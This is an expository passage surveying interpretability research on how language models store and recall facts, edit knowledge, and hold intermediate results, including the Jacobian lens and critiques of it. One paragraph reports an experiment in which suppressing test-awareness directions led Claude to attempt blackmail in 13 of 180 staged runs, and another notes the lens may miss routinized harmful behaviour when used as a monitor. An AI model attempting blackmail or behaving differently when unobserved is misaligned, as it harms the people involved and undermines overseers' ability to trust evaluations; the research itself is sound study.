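Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65–80% of the passages fitted at least one. In lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as ending in "substitutes". In upper layers they more often concerned topics, such as television shows.

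The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers turned each value into a ranked list of tokens, much as the logit lens does, and checked whether the top token was the word that actually followed the neuron's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but far below what one would expect of a lookup table. Each layer's output was a blend of many values. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value.

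Most of the patterns in this study were phrases and topics, so it showed that an MLP layer is structured like a memory, but not that it stores facts about people and places. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later re-examined these key–value pairs, and its title is consistent with the 2026 work on how readable single neurons are. Evidence about facts came from interventions.

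### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
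3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is that activation's effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

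To test whether the MLP layers were needed for recall, they restored an early activation while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. The early activation lost its effect, but restoring activations from higher layers worked almost as well as before. They hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts at the last token of a name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

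### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues do this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the layer's second matrix W as a memory that maps a key k to a value Wk. The key here is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name, whereas in the earlier account it was one neuron's input weights.

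To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the list of activations for "Space Needle" over a set of short random contexts, which gives the key kₙ. It then searches for an output vector vₙ that makes the model answer "Paris", while penalising changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally it changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (vₙ − Wkₙ) uᵀ / (uᵀkₙ), with u = C⁻¹kₙ

The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by kₙ gives exactly vₙ, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by the vector (vₙ − Wkₙ) times the fraction uᵀk / uᵀkₙ. That fraction is close to zero for names whose keys have little in common with the edited name's key, so in principle the edit barely changes their outputs.

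The test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with paraphrased prompts, where the model's answer should also change, and prompts about similar subjects, where it should stay the same. The table gives results, as percentages of cases, for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements.

| Model | New answer beats the old one | Same, for paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
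|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning inserted the new fact but also spread it to similar subjects, while ROME mostly limited the change to the edited subject. After a ROME edit making Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

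### Extracting the attribute

Causal tracing finds activations that contain enough information to restore an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information travels. For both GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they took about 1,200 facts that the model already answered correctly. They then stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over several adjacent layers. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Information from the other words therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

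By that point the activation at the name contains a lot of information about the subject. When the researchers applied the logit lens to "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at a name's last position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

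In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer updated the last position by adding a vector whose top token was the answer. Just before this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the readout at the subject's name, so attention was selecting one attribute from many. In 30% of these cases for GPT-2, and 39% for GPT-J, the weights of a single head already mapped the subject to the answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored in the attention heads, which conflicts with the idea that MLP layers store the facts and attention only moves them.

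How complicated is the selection? For some relations it comes close to a single matrix multiplication. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate it as

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the name in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model produces its answer. W and b depend only on the relation, such as "plays the instrument", so they are the same for every musician. To estimate W, the researchers measured how much a small change to each entry of s would change each entry of o, and averaged the results over eight examples. W tends to underestimate the size of the change, and the constant β corrects for this.

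They tested this on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For nearly half of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. It did much worse when applied to the name's initial token vectors, as expected if the early layers have to add the attributes first. The formula can also be run backwards to find a change to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". But the formula often failed for other relations, such as the company and chief executive pairing from the previous section, so two facts that look alike in English can depend on quite different computations.

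### Why a fact has no single address

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME worked at that layer. If editing works because it changes the place where the fact is stored, ROME should work better at layers that tracing points to more strongly.

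Editing a layer did not work better for facts that tracing had located there. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 still changed them.

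The residual stream suggests one way this can happen. Suppose layer 17 normally contributes "Seattle" at the Space Needle's name. An edit to layer 6 can write "Paris" into the stream strongly enough to outweigh it, or can change the input to layer 17 so that it no longer contributes "Seattle". Both change the answer without changing the weights that held the original fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it normally does. The result removes what had seemed the best independent check on tracing, though it doesn't make tracing useless.

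Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on tests of 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the activation at a name from one layer into all the layers above it, which stops further processing of the name. The earliest layer from which the models still gave the right answer was, on average, about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The researchers then tested which layers below that point the model could do without by feeding those layers activations from a different name. The name could skip at least one layer in 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen, but it usually needed several. On this view, an edit can succeed at any stage the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored.

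Extending the search to deeper layers revealed a second set that could do the same job for about 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models normally use these alternatives or only do so when an experimenter disables the usual route.

Some researchers, including Yao and colleagues in 2024, study knowledge circuits, the whole set of attention heads and MLP layers that together produce a fact, rather than looking for a single place where it is stored. The circuits seem to differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while attention plays a larger part in Qwen-type ones. Results from GPT-2 and GPT-J therefore need checking before being applied to newer models.

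Recall can also involve parallel routes. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date in the prompt, such as who held an office in a given year. In four open models, the date affected the answer by two routes. In the first route, the date changed the activation at the subject's name, and attention heads then read the answer from there. In the second, the last position attended directly to the date, and MLP layers at that position raised the score of the answer for that year. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and their effects were additive.

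### Edits that don't reach the consequences

If a language model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France and is no longer a Seattle landmark. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for such consequences, and found that prominent editing methods often fail them.

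This is unsurprising given how ROME works. It chooses the new output so that the model gives the right answer for one relation and one name. If the model separately associates the Space Needle with the United States, nothing in the procedure removes that association. A question about Seattle's landmarks starts from a different name and so from a different key. Some consequences also require the model to combine the edited fact with another one, which models can fail to do even with facts they learned in training. An edited model can therefore pass every paraphrase test and still give contradictory answers.

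### Facts that work in only one direction

Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both took two edits. Ordinary training produces the same asymmetry, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*.

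*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could have seen the facts before. They fine-tuned models on the resulting sentences. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description always came first. When the researchers prompted the models with the description of a celebrity whose name had always come first, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

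A memory with a single entry shows why this can happen. Let k be a key of length 1 that stands for Barrington, let v be a value that stands for the film, and let the weights be W = vkᵀ. Then

Wk = v(k · k) = v, but Wv = v(k · v)

The first product retrieves the film from the name. The second starts from the film and gives a multiple of v, not k, and that multiple is close to zero if k and v are nearly perpendicular. Retrieving the name from the film requires a different matrix, kvᵀ. Sentences that put the name first train the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film, so they don't push the weights towards kvᵀ. Real models are more complex, but they have the same asymmetry.

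The training method affects how well a model recalls facts in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks as well as to continue text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning procedure raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

Training on more ordinary text is a poor remedy, because most facts appear rarely and may never appear in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

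The reversal curse is easy to miss in a model's output. When a model correctly names the film Daphne Barrington directed, its answer doesn't show that it would fail to name her if asked who directed the film.

### Facts tied to a kind of question

In a database, a fact has one entry that every query about it uses. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. They asked each of 105 versions about every fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, and judging a statement true or false.

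If all formats drew on one stored fact, a model that could retrieve the fact in one format should also be able to use it in any other format it had learned to handle. In symbols, let E(f, t) be the point in training at which fact f becomes available in format t. The prediction is

E(f, t) ≤ max(earliest E(f, t′) for any other format t′, point at which the model becomes competent at t)

The fact arrived late or never in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, and the figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Facts that a model could produce itself, for instance in answer to an open question, usually carried over to other formats much better than facts it could only recognise among options. Multiple-choice results can therefore overstate what a model can recall unprompted.

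The researchers also looked for the difference inside models. For each pair of fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that the model needed for that pair but not for others. In OLMo-2-7B, on questions about countries' official languages, removing such a set lowered accuracy on its own pair by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search penalised sets that affected other formats, so it favoured specialised components over shared ones. The results show that models have format-specific components, but models may also have a store shared across formats.

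Writing out reasoning partly avoids the problem. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the question's own format cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Removing components for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first (11–31%) than when it answered directly (at most 8%). The written steps may have let the model reach the fact through several formats at once.

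This matters for attempts to delete dangerous or private information from a model. Elhelo and colleagues warn that a method aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in others, or recoverable through written reasoning. Someone who tested the model only in the targeted format would then wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

Sometimes a model has no fact to recall and should say "I don't know". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It found that features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features that respond to well-known people and things suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates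 these known-entity features, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name does not activate them, so the features for declining stay active.

The weakness is that a model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. In a toy example with invented numbers, let f be the familiarity of a name, from 0 to 1, and let the score for "I don't know" be 4 − 5f. The model gives whichever response scores highest.

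| Question about | Familiarity f | Score for "I don't know" | Score of best answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | −1 | 6 (recalled) | Correct answer |
| An unknown person | 0 | 4 | 1 (guess) | "I don't know" |
| A familiar name, fact not stored | 0.8 | 0 | 1 (guess) | Guess |

The guess in the last row is no better supported than the one in the second row. The model gives it only because the familiar name has suppressed the alternative. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in what the model has stored, and it can look just like the correct answer about Jordan.

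Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists and don't claim to measure how common it is. So the known-entity mechanism explains some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's hallucinations, but the study doesn't show what share, or whether newer models hallucinate for the same reason.

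## How does a model hold an intermediate result it never writes down?

Recalling that Michael Jordan played basketball takes one stored fact, while naming the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is called a two-hop question. Texas is its bridge entity, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that immediately answers "Austin" does so without first writing "Texas". It may work out Texas internally, or it may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it can go directly from one to the other.

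### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and manually grouped the active features by meaning. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model appears to use both paths at once.

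The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the model itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals. They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento". In some swaps, all with replacements that were not US states, the new features had to be activated more strongly.

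The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to the answer on the original prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that the path through Texas adds 4 points to the score for "Austin" and the direct path adds 2. Replacing Texas with California moves the 4 points to "Sacramento", which then beats "Austin" 4 to 2 even though the direct path is still active. On the original prompt, the direct path alone would also have produced "Austin" if every other city scored below 2.

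### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a large set of trained features (30 million in this case) and substantial interpretation for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a less laborious way to look for unstated intermediate results, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret what neurons write, ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, now or later.

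A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. Here the inputs are the entries of the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the outputs are the entries of the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

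J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling and the unembedding matrix U:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The averaging separates what a direction represents from how the model uses it on any one prompt. In the made-up example below, a researcher nudges activations along the same direction in four texts and records how the scores of two words change.

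| Text | Change in "spider" | Change in "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A story about something in a web | +2 | 0 |
| A list of small animals | +2 | 0 |
| A question about a number of legs | 0 | +2 |
| A recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 |

Judging by the third text alone, the direction means "eight". The average gives "spider", which is the better label.

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, so it doesn't correct for differences between layers. In *J-Space*, Louapre (2026) compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22–24, before words for body parts replaced it.

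The tuned lens, by contrast, tends to jump ahead to the answer. On a two-hop prompt to Claude with the bridge entity Mars and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six kinds of prompt with known intermediate results, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens recovered more of those results than the tuned lens or the logit lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They see this as an advantage because they want to read what the activation currently contains, not forecast the output.

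According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averaging over positions favours features that change slowly over the course of a text and affect the output, and tests on open models supported this. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the Jacobian's strength comes from short distances and a few particular positions, so the average mostly reflects effects on the current output or the output soon after. The paper treats the remaining pairs of positions as noise that researchers could leave out.

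### What is the J-space?

The lens supplies one direction for every token in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the entries in the activation, and enough of them combined can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. The J-space is the set of activations that can be produced by adding at most k J-lens directions, each in a non-negative amount, where k is usually 25 or less. Despite the name, it isn't a separate region of the network. Any activation can be split into the nearest point in that set, called its J-space part, and a remainder.

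The researchers added directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened at around 25 directions. Those directions never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token.

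Several directions can describe one idea, so 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, even counting words that appeared at any middle layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, the readout contained nearly all of them once Claude had read the first few, including ones it had not reached yet. The activations seem to have represented the category, with the individual animals appearing as a by-product.

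### Swapping the bridge entity

A word in the readout may still play no part in the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another and watched the output. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, recovers the amounts of the two directions in h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the edited one contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside the plane of those two directions stays the same.

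On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the new answer ranked first in 70% of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", it would be swapping part of the answer too, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

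The same method worked on intermediate results that are not facts:

- After the line "The soldier marched into the night,", the readout at the start of the next line contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The edit altered a word that comes before the rhyme, so the model had been choosing its words to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
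- A prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small". The readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long".
- In a game with choices A and B, the prompt told the model whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. The readout at the final full stop contained words for repeating or switching, and exchanging them reversed the model's choice.

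With arithmetic, several intermediate results appeared in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the readout, the sum 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network, the product 42 at about 79%, and the answer 49 only in the final layers. In separate patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

A representation of France is most useful if the model can pass it to any operation that takes a country. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same France-to-China swap to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. But across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, possibly because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents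 them along directions that differ from those of the number tokens.

The approach also seems to extend to images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a related lens to vision-language models, which take both images and text. It used 40 multi-hop questions about countries shown by their flags. Replacing the directions for the initial concept could redirect the final answer, and also replacing those for the intermediate concept gave better control.

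### A small part with most of the effect

These experiments leave open whether J-lens directions are special, since a concept also leaves traces elsewhere in the activation that might have the same effects. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" some concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

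They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using one part or the other at equal strength. In a second experiment, they did the same with the bridge entities of 90 two-hop questions, where the J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance. The table shows how often the new item reached the model's top five answers in the naming task, and how often the answer matching the new entity came first in the two-hop task.

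| Swapped component | Naming an item | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The two-hop result is more informative, since the model never has to output the bridge entity. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect on two-hop answers also passed through the J-space. Later layers apparently recomputed the concept from the remainder and wrote it back in a form the lens can read.

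A linear probe for the bridge entity could therefore succeed by reading the 85–90% of the variance that has little direct effect on the answer.

### What survives without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, over a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression, while most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

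In tests on 14 tasks, the altered Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, it scored well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5. It did equally badly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, so the alteration impaired some recall as well as reasoning. It reduced the model's ability to produce a fact more than its ability to recognise one.

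The model kept much more of its accuracy on school-level maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is probably because it no longer has to hold a number in its activations once it has written the number down.

Claude sometimes used the same information through the J-space for one task and without it for another. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the readout in both cases, but only the question about authors depended on it. In another example, the readout contained no numbers when Claude broke lines of text at about the right place. Numbers did appear when it had to state the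 length of a line, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the computations that bypass the J-space as automatic and those that need it as flexible. They say they can't predict which kind a new task will use. This limits the lens's usefulness as a safety monitor, because a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might not show up in the lens.

### Does it hold up in another model?

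Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, to review the paper before its release. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the central claim that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He finds the A/B game evidence especially hard to explain any other way, but is less convinced by the more detailed claims about the J-space's structure.

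His main rival explanation concerns two-hop recall. Suppose that the directions for countries and capitals are built from shared parts:

France = French + country, Paris = French + capital

China = Chinese + country, Beijing = Chinese + capital

A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could answer Paris without ever looking up the capital of France. It could pick up "French" from "champagne" and "capital" from the question, and add them to get Paris. Swapping France for China would still change the answer to Beijing, because it replaces "French" with "Chinese". But if the model worked this way, swapping Paris for Beijing at the same layers should work about as well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the bridge entity (France in this example) had a larger effect than swapping the answer.

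That check gave the opposite result in Nanda's own replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 text samples. On two-hop recall, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, which may be related in this way. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed, either because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. The multilingual and typing-error experiments worked. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling it to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the readout. The replication therefore supports the general idea of a readable working memory, but the clearest evidence for genuine two-step recall still comes from Claude.

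The replication also found that on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, the readout often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to notice a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this new finding preliminary, but it raises the possibility that a model represents both the results of its processing and the kind of processing it is about to do.

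Nanda expects the lens to produce false positives and miss some concepts, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also worries about experiments in which the model writes a long response after an edit. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" while Claude faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. Claude then mentioned being in a test far less often, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The edit may have removed the model's recognition of the test, or it may have made those words harder to write, which would also change its later reasoning. Nanda expects some real effect, since before the edit the model had refrained from blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

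He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, offer a stricter test of whether a later stage does any reasoning with what it receives. If a patch from a prompt about China changes an answer from Paris to Beijing, the activation may have carried "China", which later layers used to look up the capital, or it may already have carried "Beijing". He and Wu construct cases in which these two possibilities give different answers. In the first text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The model is asked where the football is in the first text, and the researchers replace the message about who holds it with the one from the second text. If the receiving part doesn't use the message, the answer is "room". If it passes on an answer computed elsewhere, the answer is "kitchen". If it takes "Bill" from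 the message and looks him up in the first text, the answer is "hospital".

In a 6.9-million-parameter language model that He and Wu designed for the test, the answer was "hospital" or its equivalent in 97% of cases. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, got the same results on accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching, even though one passed on finished answers and the other combined information. The usual tests can therefore miss this difference entirely. He and Wu worked mainly with small networks built for the purpose, so their results don't settle what Claude does.

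### How much does the method presuppose?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, argues that the lens by design measures how strongly an activation affects what the model will say. It is therefore unsurprising that its directions support verbal report, and most of their other properties may follow from that. He adds that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, captures much of the same structure.

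The objection is strongest against the naming experiments and weaker against the spider and Spanish-passage experiments. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" produces "6", or that swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the choice of author but not the language of the continuation. Hoel himself allows that the paper is informative about how reportable information may help with multi-step reasoning.

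His other criticisms concern the layers. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into an early stage, a middle "workspace" and a late stage that prepares the output, partly because the geometry of Sonnet 4.5's J-lens directions forms three blocks when compared across layers. They concede that the line between the middle and late stages was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel also cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the three sharp blocks, though he cautions that it isn't an exact replication. Nanda's comparison on Qwen gave four or five overlapping bands. The evidence for three stages is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the effects of the swaps.

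Researchers also disagree about whether the findings bear on consciousness. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider them a landmark, according to Louapre's summary of their commentary, but Hoel thinks they rest on a trivial theory of consciousness.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". To extend it to longer words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from passages that lead up to a given word. This let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. A readout is also an unordered list, so it may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the eight legs belong to the spider.

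### Which item belongs to which?

The text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" contains the same words as "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam". To answer "Who loves pie?", a model has to record which name goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. The model has to do it while reading, because the weights can't contain the pairings.

In 2024 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models attach matching binding vectors to items that belong together. In simplified form, the activations are

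Pete + b₁, jam + b₁, Ann + b₂, pie + b₂

and the model answers by finding the name whose tag matches that of "pie". Their experiments used only two or three pairs at a time. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists. The prevailing view was that models retrieve an item by its position: "pie" is in the second pair, so the answer is the name in the second pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more mechanisms. The lexical one looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. The reflexive one uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model sets up earlier.

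The reflexive pointer exists because attention can only move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, so a search for the name whose activation contains "tea" would fail.

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms select the same item. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last position's activation from one prompt into another:

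| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

Without the patch, the model answers "tea". If the patch carries a position signal for "pair 2" from the second prompt, the answer is "jam", from pair 2 of the original prompt. A lexical signal for "the pair with Ann" gives "ale", and a reflexive signal points to "pie".

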